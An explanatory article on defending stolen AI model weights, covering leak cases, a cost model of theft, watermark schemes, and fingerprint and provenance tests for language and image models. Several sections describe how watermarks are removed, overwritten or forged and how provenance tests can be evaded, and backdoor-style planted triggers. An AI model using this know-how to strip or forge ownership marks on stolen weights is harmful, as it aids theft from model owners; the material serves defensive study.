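# Defending stolen AI model weights: watermarks, key locks, fine-tuning tests and secure APIs

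## What a stolen model is and what its owner can still do

Protecting model weights is a branch of computer security that treats a trained AI model as property. It covers how an owner can keep outsiders from copying the model and what the owner can still do once somebody has a copy. Companies have a commercial interest in this protection. The US policy research organisation RAND (2024) added that future models may matter for national security, so a theft could also harm people who never did business with the owner.

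### Weights, and what it costs to use them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its designers choose the order of the operations, which is the architecture. Training sets the numbers, which are the weights, or parameters. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, a survey of the field, write training as a search for the smallest average error:

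minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ L(Φ(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of N training examples, yᵢ is the right answer to it, Φ is the architecture, θ is all the weights, and L measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. Once the search ends, the data and the training program are no longer needed. To answer a new question x, a computer works out Φ(x; θ), which requires only the architecture and the weights, so a copy of these is enough to run the model. RAND says a thief who already has the weights also needs computing power and the architecture. It considers the architecture harder to guard than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and leave, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

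Fine-tuning is the same minimisation, except that it starts from existing weights instead of random ones and normally uses far fewer examples. As a rule of thumb, running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its owner trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about as much computation as writing 300,000 answers of a thousand tokens each, while training it from scratch would take as much as writing 6 billion such answers.

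RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model. (RAND converts the running cost to $0.0065 "per word", which must be a slip for a thousand words.) At that price per token, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models date from 2023 and the figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The thief also saves more than the cost of computing power. Jiang and colleagues list a well-designed network, a large, good-quality dataset and scarce expertise among the things a developer must pay for, and the weights file is the product of all of them.

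An owner can sell a model by handing over the file, which gives the buyer white-box access to read, test and change the weights. Or the owner can keep the file on their own servers and sell answers, which gives the buyer black-box access. Jiang and colleagues expect customers to prefer white-box access, and note that it exposes the model to plain copying and fine-tuning. After a theft, the thief has white-box access, while an owner who suspects that a rival website runs the stolen model can usually only send the site questions.

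### Four events that all pass for theft

News stories and research papers use "stealing a model" to mean at least four different things, and a defence against one may give no protection against another.

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file. An intruder or an employee can take the file from the owner's machines, or someone can extract it from a device that stores the model. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), who propose locking models with a secret key in *Deep-Lock*, consider devices more exposed because an attacker can extract the model as ordinary software and give it to any number of people.

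An authorised recipient can leak a model without a break-in. The owner sends the file to a customer or researcher under an agreement, and the recipient, or someone who works for them, passes it on.

An outsider can imitate a model without taking its weights by buying normal access, asking it a great many questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation. US agencies accused six China-based firms of it in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Alam and Mukhopadhyay reserve "model stealing" for imitation and call the use of a copied model "model piracy", so a paper on defences against model stealing may be of no use to an owner whose weights have been stolen.

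The fourth event is unauthorised use of a model that never left its server. Criminals find an unprotected server or a stolen access key and run the model at somebody else's expense, which security firms call LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case from Google's threat researchers in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. In Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), Symantec's researchers wrote of "the stolen model" when they described such an attack tool, although the tool only uses models that stay on their owners' machines. A victim can revoke a stolen key, but nobody can revoke a copied model file. The service that resold the access in Google's case has announced several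 outages, probably because victims revoked their keys.

| Event | What the outsider ends up with | What can help the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The weights | Beforehand: caps on how much data may leave the servers, and hardware that never releases the weights. Afterwards: a key lock, a design that makes retraining costly, and a watermark or fingerprint as proof |
| Leak by an authorised recipient | The weights, and perhaps the key that came with them | A different mark in each recipient's copy; sealed hardware at the recipient's site; a design that makes retraining costly |
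| Imitation through outputs | A new model with different weights | Limits on queries and monitoring of them; marks that carry over into the imitation |
| Unauthorised use | Access, until somebody cuts it off | Guarding and revoking access keys; alerts on unusual spending |

A key lock (a change that makes the model perform badly without a secret key) does little against a leak by a customer who legitimately holds the key, unless the key sits in hardware that the customer cannot open. But the owner can find the culprit if each user gets a unique key, because a pirated copy can then be traced to one of them. Jiang and colleagues list this traceability among the requirements for such schemes.

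### The leaks on public record

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from authorised recipients. Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them for download on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. He mentioned that the copy carried a watermark, but this did not prevent people from downloading it.

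The most recent case is less clear. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered on 6 October 2026 that an outsider was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's timeline, records that the company at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November the company corrected this, saying that the attacker had accessed secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, gives the wording as "incomplete models". Fireworks has not said publicly whose models these were, how much was missing, or whether the incomplete weights would run.

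The exposure may matter less than it first appears. Fireworks mainly sells access to open models, whose weights anyone may download. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that one affected customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to serve open models. Some of the exposed weights may therefore have already been public, though a customer's own fine-tuned version would be secret. Fireworks also connects the October credential breach with a group that sells stolen access to models, which has more use for access keys than for an incomplete model file.

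By mid-November 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a complete set of weights for a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day, whose developer keeps the weights private). Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that the public knows of few cases in which hostile parties took weights, though there are many reports of distillation. The article covered letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. None of the companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

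The lack of reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Even though Fireworks was looking, it took about a month to go from "no evidence" to a confirmed exposure. A careful intruder who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and a company that did notice might have reasons not to disclose the theft.

### Describing the thief

Whether a defence works depends heavily on who attacks it. Five variables are enough to describe the thief in most of the published experiments.

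- **The weights held.** The thief may have the complete file, a part of it, or a complete file in locked form.
- **Knowledge of the defence.** At one extreme the thief does not suspect that the model has any protection. At the other he has read the paper that describes it.
- **The secret key.** Some defences have one and some do not. Where one exists, the thief may lack it, hold it as a former customer, or try to extract it from a device.
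- **The share of training data.** Experimenters usually give this as a percentage of the original set. Similar data from elsewhere can serve the same purpose.
- **The compute.** This sets how long the thief can afford to retrain, and how many failed attempts he can pay for.

In Deep-Lock, Alam and Mukhopadhyay assume that the thief knows the model's structure and every locked weight, has 10% of the training data, has the skill and machines to train any network, and lacks only the key. These assumptions are generous to the thief, as they should be, but 10% of the data may still be too little. RAND points out that developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a thief can do the same. The 10% figure is therefore much more realistic for a company with a private archive of, say, medical images than for the developer of a general language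 model.

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how the defence works. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its method. Even if the enemy captures the machine and the manual, the messages should stay safe as long as the key does. Kerckhoffs's principle applies almost unchanged to models, because methods appear in published papers, engineers change employers, and the insider who copies the weights may well have helped to install the lock. After a leak, the owner can also replace a key much more easily than a whole method.

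The principle is hardest to satisfy for defences that have no key. A design that only slows retraining has no secret left once the thief understands it, so its strength depends entirely on how much work retraining still takes for a thief who does. An experiment in which the thief fine-tunes with standard settings and ignores the protection can show that a defence fails, but not that it holds.

### What theft is worth

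Let B be the cost of building an equally good model without the stolen weights, and U the cost of making the stolen one usable. The theft is then worth B − U to the thief. U has two parts: L, the cost of getting past any lock, and F, the cost of adapting the model to the thief's own purpose. Against this gain stand the cost A of acquiring the file and the loss R that the thief must expect from being found out, which is the penalty multiplied by its probability. Theft pays when

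B − (L + F) > A + R

If the stolen file is unprotected and already does what the thief wants, L and F are close to zero and the theft is worth nearly B. If a lock forces the thief to repeat a tenth of the original training, and cost is proportional to computation, L is 0.1 B. The stolen model is then still worth 0.9 B, or about $70 million using the reported figure for GPT-4. A lock removes the profit only if getting past it costs the thief almost as much as training a fresh model. This is a much stricter test than whether the stolen model performs badly on the day of the theft.

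B is the cost of the cheapest route to an equal model, which may not be training from scratch. Imitating a model through its outputs can cost less, and so can downloading a free open model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports a claim by Moonshot, a Chinese developer, that its downloadable Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some closed ones at certain tasks. Where an open model is good enough, stealing a closed one gains little. For a group without the chips or people to train a frontier model, B has no upper limit, and a defence that adds a few million dollars to U will not deter it. The inequality also leaves out time. Khanna worries about speed, writing that theft by China could erase the American lead with a click.

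A defence can raise any of the four cost terms. Watermarks and fingerprints can raise R by helping an owner prove ownership. A key lock raises L by blocking use. Designs that resist retraining raise F, the cost of adaptation. Trusted hardware, limits on outgoing data and selling answers instead of the model file all raise A by keeping the weights out of reach. Jiang and colleagues divide defences more coarsely into reactive methods, meant to establish ownership after an infringement, and proactive methods, meant to prevent it.

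The terms affect some thieves more than others. R is large for a company that sells a product under its own name in a country with working courts, and close to zero for a foreign intelligence service. Even for the company, R depends on whether the owner can show that the model behind the company's website is the stolen one, often with only black-box access.

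## Watermarks: planting proof of ownership in the weights

A watermark is a secret signal that an owner plants in a model to help prove later that a rival is running a stolen copy. To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether it contains the same signal. The signal can be in the weights, in which case the owner needs the suspect model's file to find it, or in the model's answers to secret questions, which the owner can ask through a website.

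### What a watermark must do

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a neural network. They adapted their requirements from image watermarking. The mark must not make the model worse, and it must survive ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and compression. It should also carry enough information to be useful, stay hidden from outsiders, and take little time to plant and read. A network is in one way easier to mark than a photograph, because changes to individual weights don't matter as long as the model performs as well as before, while viewers notice changes to a photograph.

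In a dispute, the owner also needs assurance that an innocent developer's model will practically never appear to carry the mark (a false positive) and that a thief cannot fake a claim of his own. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) defines such requirements as games that an attacker must almost always lose, even if he knows the algorithm. The attacker tries to remove the mark while keeping the model accurate, to convince a third party that the owner's mark is his, or to prepare a key in advance that "finds" a mark in models he has never seen.

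An attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat any watermark by training a new model without it. Adi and colleagues therefore assume the attacker has limited time. Roughly, their kind of watermark counts as hard to remove if any procedure that removes it could also produce an equally accurate model from arbitrary starting weights in the same time. The cost inequality set the same standard for locks.

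### A message in the weights

The method of Uchida and colleagues plants a message of T bits in one layer of an image network while the network trains. Such a layer consists of many small filters that slide over the picture. The order of the filters does not matter, provided the next layer matches it, so the owner averages them and writes the result as a list w of M numbers. The owner also draws a secret table X of random numbers, with T rows and M columns. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in w by the number at the same position in row j, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

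bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

If w is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the row is (1, −2, 0.5), the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the bit is 1. Without X, an outsider does not know which sums to compute.

In an unmarked network the bits come out at random. To make them spell the owner's message b, training minimises two errors at once:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ · E_R(w)

E₀ is the ordinary error on the task, E_R is the error in the message, and λ (0.01 in the experiments) sets how much the message counts. The second error is

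E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], with yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ)

where σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The same formula trains a simple classifier, but the roles are different here. A classifier's inputs stay fixed while training adjusts the multipliers. Here the multipliers X stay fixed while training adjusts w.

Embedding the message during training does little harm because a large network has far more weights than it needs, and many different settings of them work about equally well. The extra term steers training towards a good setting that also encodes the message. When the researchers forced the message into a network after training, the network performed worse.

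In the main test, they planted 256 bits in a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The marked network got 7.97% of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. The difference of seven pictures is surely noise. When each bit depended on a single number in w instead of being spread over all of them, the error rose to 8.21%. The message survived fine-tuning and stayed complete after the researchers set 65% of the parameters to zero.

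### How unlikely a chance match is

Suppose that an owner's message has 64 bits and that a suspect model matches 58 of them. If the model has nothing to do with the owner's, each bit is like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of six or fewer mismatches is the number of ways to choose the mismatched bits, divided by the number of possible messages:

P = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,6)] / 2⁶⁴ = 83,278,001 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹²

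This is about 4.5 in a trillion. An owner who checked a million unrelated models would have about a 4.5 in a million chance of wrongly accusing anyone.

The calculation assumes that the bits match independently. If the 64 bits were really 32 pairs whose two bits always matched or failed together, an unrelated model would only need to match 29 of the 32 pairs. The probability of that is 1.3 in a million, about 280,000 times higher than with independent bits. A random key like the one Uchida and colleagues recommend justifies the assumption, because each row of X is drawn independently and is equally likely to give a positive or negative sum for any weights chosen without regard to X. The assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for a key that reads the signs of individual weights, because training may push many weights in the same direction.

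The owner must also choose the key before the suspect model appears. Someone who chooses it afterwards can try random keys until one fits, which would take about 220 billion attempts on average to match 58 bits. A single graphics card could do that for a short list of weights. The chance of such a match by coincidence is only 4.5 in a trillion, but the match is still weak evidence against a dishonest claimant unless the owner can prove when the key was chosen.

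### Secret questions with planted answers

Adi and colleagues put the mark in the model's behaviour. The owner collects unusual inputs, such as abstract pictures, and assigns each a wrong answer. The owner trains the model on these pairs along with its normal data, or adds them later by fine-tuning. The model learns to give the planted answers to the secret inputs and behaves normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a backdoor and usually treat it as an attack. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret inputs and counts the planted answers, which requires only black-box access.

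To prevent false claims, the scheme has the owner commit to the questions and answers before any dispute. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read it until the owner opens it, and the owner cannot change its contents after handing it over. The owner can therefore show later that the questions and answers were not made up for the dispute.

Adi and colleagues also criticise the weight watermark because its key is good for only one dispute, since anyone who learns the key can erase the mark. They define a stronger check in which the owner exchanges messages with the other side to convince them without revealing the secret. Ordinary queries have a similar weakness, because the suspect website's operator can record the secret questions and block them next time.

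False-positive rates are harder to calculate for planted answers than for secret bits. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often unmarked models gave the planted answers under several schemes. For a scheme that uses pictures unrelated to the model's task, the rate was 18.56%, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten possible answers. This is probably because a network tends to give similar answers to similar odd pictures. The answers are then far from independent, so the owner needs to measure the false-positive rate on real models instead of calculating it as if they were.

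### A record of where and when a copy was held

An owner who already knows that a stolen model is theirs may still want to know how it got out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, designed a forensic watermark for this purpose, a 128-bit record of the exact time and origin of a copy, such as the data centre or server that held it. If each server's copy carries its own record, the owner can trace a stolen file to the machine it came from.

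Changes to the weights will flip some of the bits, so the record first goes through an error-correcting code, BCH(511,447). This turns 447 bits of data into 511 by adding 64 check bits, from which a decoder can find and correct a limited number of errors. The method then spreads the coded bits over R randomly chosen weights in one layer, with changes of size

γ = 6σ/√R

where σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights. To see why such small changes are readable, assume that each bit uses all R weights with its own secret pattern of plus and minus signs. Adding up the weights with these signs makes the planted changes reinforce each other, so they contribute Rγ = 6σ√R. The original weights mostly cancel and contribute about σ√R. The signal is six times the noise, although with a million weights each one moves by only 0.6% of σ.

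The mark must also survive fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues run a single batch of ordinary text through the layer, compute the direction in which training would push the weights, and remove that direction from the mark. Later training then moves the weights mostly at right angles to the mark, so it wears the mark down less. The calculation takes 0.1 seconds for one layer on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip if the weights and text are already in memory. The researchers tested one layer of a language model and assumed that others would behave similarly.

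After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens at a range of learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), the share of wrong bits before correction was "below 3%". The decoder recovered all 128 bits of the record correctly.

These two results do not quite fit together. A BCH code of this length needs nine check bits for every error it can correct, so 64 check bits can correct seven errors in 511 bits, or 1.4%. An error rate of 3% would mean 15 errors. The results would be consistent if the true error rate was well below 3%, or if the researchers used a shortened code with only the 128 data bits and 64 check bits, which could correct seven errors in 192, or 3.6%. The paper does not mention a shortened code. The full recovery is plausible, but it does not follow from the reported error rate.

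The larger gap is that Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. Their 1.2 million tokens of training is very little even for ordinary fine-tuning. Elsewhere in the paper, they compress models heavily and repair them with 50 million to a billion tokens of training, and a thief who did this would test the mark much more severely. A thief who obtained two copies with different records could subtract one file from the other. If the copies were otherwise identical, the difference would come only from the two marks, and he would know where to look. This kind of attack, called collusion, is a problem for anyone who gives every server or customer a different mark. One defense is to choose the codes so that a mixture of several copies still points to the people who combined them.

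### Removing a mark

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) assumes a thief who knows which layers carry the watermark and has the original training data, but lacks the computing power to train a model from scratch. The thief's simplest attack is to fine-tune the model. In their harshest test of the 2017 weight watermark, Yao and colleagues trained only the marked layer and the output layer, which concentrated the changes where they would most damage the watermark. The share of watermark bits that still matched fell to 74% in one network and 70% in another.

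A 70% match on 256 independent bits would happen by chance less than once in ten billion times. This is still strong evidence of ownership if the owner deposited the key with a notary before the theft, but it is much weaker if the owner might have searched for a key that fits.

Overwriting, in which the thief plants his own mark in the same weights, does more damage. The two messages pull the weights in different directions, so the new one tends to destroy the old one. When Yao and colleagues made the thief's message count a thousand times as heavily as usual in training, the match with the original message fell to 53.9%, barely better than chance. The network still classified 92.9% of pictures correctly.

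NeuralMark hides which weights carry the message. The owner generates a secret key K and passes it through a hash function, a standard cryptographic calculation whose output looks random and which nobody knows how to reverse. The output, b = H(K), is the message and also determines which weights carry it. The method repeats the bits of b along the list of weights and keeps only the weights matched with a 1. By default it does this for four rounds, each time on the weights that remain, and then averages neighbouring weights to make the message less sensitive to small changes. Each round keeps about half of the weights, and a thief with a different key keeps a different half. If the hashes behave like random strings, after four rounds only about one in sixteen of the owner's weights will also be on the thief's list.

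Under the thousandfold attack, the NeuralMark message still matched completely. Training with larger steps damaged it more. The match fell to 92% at a learning rate of 0.01 and to chance at 0.1, but at 0.1 the model's accuracy also dropped from about 94% to 75%. A thief with the original data might recover some of that accuracy by training further.

Some removal methods need no training. The 2017 weight watermark depends on the order of the filters in the layer before the marked one, though not on the order of those in the marked layer itself. A thief can shuffle the earlier layer's filters and adjust the marked layer to match, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes the secret sums come out wrong. The owner can undo the shuffle by comparing the file with the original, at least if the thief has changed little else. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language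 Models* (2025) lists reordering and rescaling among the attacks that earlier language-model schemes struggle with, and relies instead on invariants, quantities that these changes do not affect.

Distillation removes a weight watermark completely, because the imitator trains new weights. Planted answers often disappear too. Yang and colleagues explain that the secret questions usually look nothing like the model's normal inputs, so the network handles them with separate neurons, whose behavior an imitator never copies by asking normal questions. They used Adi and colleagues' abstract-picture method to watermark a ten-class image model, which then gave the planted answer every time. An imitation trained on the model's full outputs gave it 44% of the time, and one trained on only its final answers gave it 25% of the time.

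DeepTracer builds its secret questions from ordinary pictures. It shrinks pictures from four typical classes, combines them into one, and labels the result with the class that an unmarked model finds least likely. An extra training term makes the model treat these combined pictures like genuine members of that class. The owner then keeps only the questions that work on the marked model and on a trial imitation of it, and fail on an unmarked model. With these questions, the same two imitations gave the planted answer 99% and 75% of the time, and no unmarked model in the test ever did. Yang and colleagues treat any rate above 20% as proof.

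Some of their successes mean less than they seem to. One attack produced a copy that gave every planted answer but classified only 26% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it would be of little use to a thief. All the experiments also use image classifiers. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, also for image models. It trains a simulated imitation alongside the marked model, checks whether the imitation has picked up the planted answers, and uses its errors to adjust the marked model. The share of planted answers in real imitations rose sharply after one pass through the data. The paper assumes that the thief knows the model has a watermark but not what form it takes, which is too optimistic by Kerckhoffs's principle.

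### Rival claims of ownership

A thief can leave the owner's watermark in place and produce one of his own. With the 2017 weight watermark, he can do this without changing the model. He picks any message, keeps the weights fixed, and trains the key X until it extracts that message from them. Yao and colleagues did this and obtained a perfect match. Both the owner and the thief can then show a court a working key.

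NeuralMark makes this much harder by requiring that the message be the hash of the key. The thief can no longer choose the message first, and he cannot improve a bad key step by step, because any small change to the key produces a completely different message. Yao and colleagues show why the hash must also select the weights. If a thief could claim any set of weights as his secret selection, he could take a simple key that reads each weight's sign directly, compute its hash, and then pick weights whose signs match that hash. The forged watermark would then pass verification.

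A match requires at least 88.29% of the 256 bits, or 227 bits, to agree. A random key has a probability below 1 in 2¹²⁸ of reaching this threshold, so forging one by trial and error is infeasible. In a test of ten random counterfeit messages, about 49% of the bits matched the marked networks, as expected by chance. The test did not include a clever attack, so the resistance to forgery rests more on the argument about the hash function than on the experiment.

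A hash doesn't prove who planted a mark first. If the thief properly adds a second mark with his own key, the stolen copy contains both. Two proposed solutions rely on a third party that everyone trusts. Yao and colleagues point out that the owner can give this party a version with only the original mark, while the thief has no version with only his. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead derives the mark from the owner's digital signature, so the third party can check who signed it before looking for it in the model.

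Forgery has become easier since then. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) plant a watermark, which they call a stain, by editing a few weights in a finished model. They insert a detector neuron that responds to a random direction in the network's internal features, then construct a picture that activates it strongly. Ordinary pictures hardly affect it. The method needs no training or data, so an owner can give every customer a differently stained copy of the same model. But a thief can use it just as easily, and the researchers warn that forging attacks are "easy to perform".

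Staining has two mathematical limits on false positives. The first covers a detector chosen at random and becomes stricter as the number of internal features grows. The second covers a particular detector and uses only a count of the ordinary inputs that set it off in a test. In the experiments, no ordinary picture produced a stronger response than the trigger, but the second guarantee is still modest. If none of 100,000 independent test inputs sets off the detector, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.7%. This limits how often ordinary inputs trigger the stain in the marked model, not the probability of accusing an innocent developer, so it is not comparable to the 4.5 in a trillion figure.

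### Marks in large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image models. Yao and colleagues also watermarked two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with almost no loss of quality, but they ran the attacks above on image classifiers.

For language models, "watermark" often means a statistical signature in the generated text, which does not help against weight theft. *SAME* (2026) distinguishes this kind from marks in the parameters and marks that respond to triggers. The program that runs the model normally adds the signature by slightly changing how it picks each next word. A thief who has the weights can write his own program and leave the signature out.

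Recent schemes for marking the models themselves report good results. *SEAL* (2025) reports that checks with access to the weights misread an average of 0.95% of the watermark's bits after fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits) and merging with other models. That is less than one bit in a 64-bit message. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports reliable verification after fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation. *SAME* teaches the model a private vocabulary, which the owner can use to write new secret questions for each check. This should help against a website operator who records and blocks old questions.

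But people fine-tune, quantise and merge models for ordinary reasons. A thief who has read the paper would target the mark, for instance by planting marks of the same type over it or by training the model to ignore unfamiliar vocabulary. The image experiments with overwriting suggest that targeted attacks can do much more damage: the 2017 watermark kept most of its bits under fine-tuning but lost practically all of them to a thief who knew how it worked. Until researchers have tested language-model watermarks against similar attacks, an owner should assume that the published error rates apply only to a thief who doesn't target the mark.

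### What a mark cannot do

Even a perfect watermark does not stop a stolen model from running. It can help identify who leaked a copy or support a lawsuit against a company that sells the model's answers, but it does not protect against a thief who uses the model in private.

Reading a weight watermark also requires white-box access, as the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The owner has this access if somebody has posted the file online. If a competitor keeps the file on its own servers and offers only a website, the owner first needs other grounds for suspicion that are strong enough to persuade a court to order the competitor to hand over the weights for inspection.

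## Fingerprints: recognising a stolen model that carries no mark

An owner who never planted a watermark can still look for fingerprints, which are traits that the model picked up in training and that copies are likely to keep. A fingerprint may be a pattern in the weights or a tendency to give the same odd wrong answers. Because the owner plants nothing, fingerprinting does not reduce the model's accuracy, and it works for models that are already public or stolen. Jiang and colleagues add that it suits owners who have no right to modify the model. But nobody designed the trait as evidence, so the owner has to find out how rare it is among unrelated models and how well it survives in copies.

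Researchers use the word "fingerprint" inconsistently. Some apply it to a planted secret phrase and its response, although such a pair is a watermark. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) follow this usage in *Independence Tests for Language Models* when they describe earlier work.

### Early designs for image models

DeepJudge, a tool by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, measures the distance between an owner's model and a suspect in six ways. Four of the distances compare the outputs or activity of single neurons and whole layers, which requires white-box access. One compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer. The last compares how well they withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err:

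robustness distance = |accuracy of suspect − accuracy of owner's model|

Two unrelated models could easily be equally robust, so this distance is weak evidence on its own. DeepJudge sets a threshold for each distance using models known not to be stolen, then decides by a vote across the distances. Chen and colleagues report that DeepJudge correctly identified fine-tuned copies, pruned copies (with some of the network removed) and imitations on three image datasets and one dataset of spoken commands.

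Adversarial examples make a fragile fingerprint, because a thief can train the copy to resist them. A thief can also retrain the model for a new task with different labels, which leaves no old answers to compare. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, therefore look at how a model's answers relate to each other. For n inputs, they calculate the similarity Cᵢⱼ between the model's outputs for every pair of inputs i and j, and compare the two resulting tables:

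distance = (1/n²) · Σᵢⱼ |Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(owner)|

If the owner's model gives almost the same output for two pictures, such as a blurred cat and a fox, a retrained copy will probably also give similar outputs for both, even if it uses new labels. Guan and colleagues test for this with pictures that the owner's model gets wrong, or with composites of two pictures, because all competent models agree on easy ones. Against five kinds of theft, including adversarial training and transfer to a new task, they report an AUC of 1 in most cases. AUC is the probability that a random stolen copy looks more suspicious than a random innocent model, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

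Both designs were made for classifiers with a fixed list of answers. Language models write free text and can phrase the same answer in many ways, so they have needed new tests.

### Comparing the weights

An owner who has the suspect's file can compare the two sets of weights directly, but it is hard to decide how much similarity is suspicious. Zhu and colleagues start from the fact that the neurons within a layer have random initial weights and no natural order, so under normal training methods any other order would have been equally likely.

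Their test takes the same layer from both models and pairs each neuron in one with a neuron in the other, matching their weights as closely as possible. If the suspect descends from the owner's model, neuron 1 tends to pair with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2 and so on, because fine-tuning adjusts the neurons' weights without changing their order. If the two models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle. With ten neurons, a random shuffle puts every neuron in its own place only once in 10! = 3,628,800 tries. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the pairing doesn't need to be perfect. The test measures how closely the pairing follows the original order and converts the result into a p-value, the probability that independent models would agree at least that well. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

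Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the seven-billion-weight Llama architecture. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as many as its ancestor Llama 2 was trained on. If cost is proportional to computation, a thief who trained a stolen model that much to hide its origin would spend more than a third of the price of a new model, and the test would still detect the theft.

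Shuffling the neurons, which also garbles the 2017 watermark, takes far less work and defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version for a common type of language model, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers that come from separate tables of weights. A thief who shuffles one table has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model breaks. The test pairs up the two models' neurons twice, once using each table, and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs of models its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and on the related pairs they were practically zero. It also recognised a layer that the researchers had replaced with a new one trained to imitate the original. They replaced only one layer at a time, so a thief who rebuilt many layers might still evade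 the test.

### Comparing the answers

More often, the owner can only query the suspect. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random snippets of text to the suspect and its supposed parent, and counts how often they continue with the same token. It also counts how often the suspect agrees with controls, which are comparable models it can't descend from. The test reports a relationship only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more than with every control.

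In trials with over 600 small models, 90–95% of the relationships the method reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (its recall). These figures are for picking the right parent from a list. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

On the larger of two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to detect fainter resemblances between unrelated models. The test's 5% significance level does not prevent these false positives, because it only limits the risk of mistaking sampling noise for a real resemblance, and unrelated models can really resemble each other. The choice of controls matters even more. Precision on the same benchmark fell below 10% when the test used four random controls instead of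 57.

Shared mistakes are more distinctive than shared right answers. Scholars use them to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from, and *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies the idea to models. The method puts 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the owner's model and keeps 40 that it gets wrong. These are questions where the model is confident, mostly picks the same wrong option when the options are reordered, and answers differently from an unrelated model. In one illustration, a chat model matched its parent's answers on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

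The main trial covered 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma caught 86 of the related pairs (87.8%). It caught 93.5% in another trial that varied how operators run a model, for instance with hidden instructions or retrieved documents.

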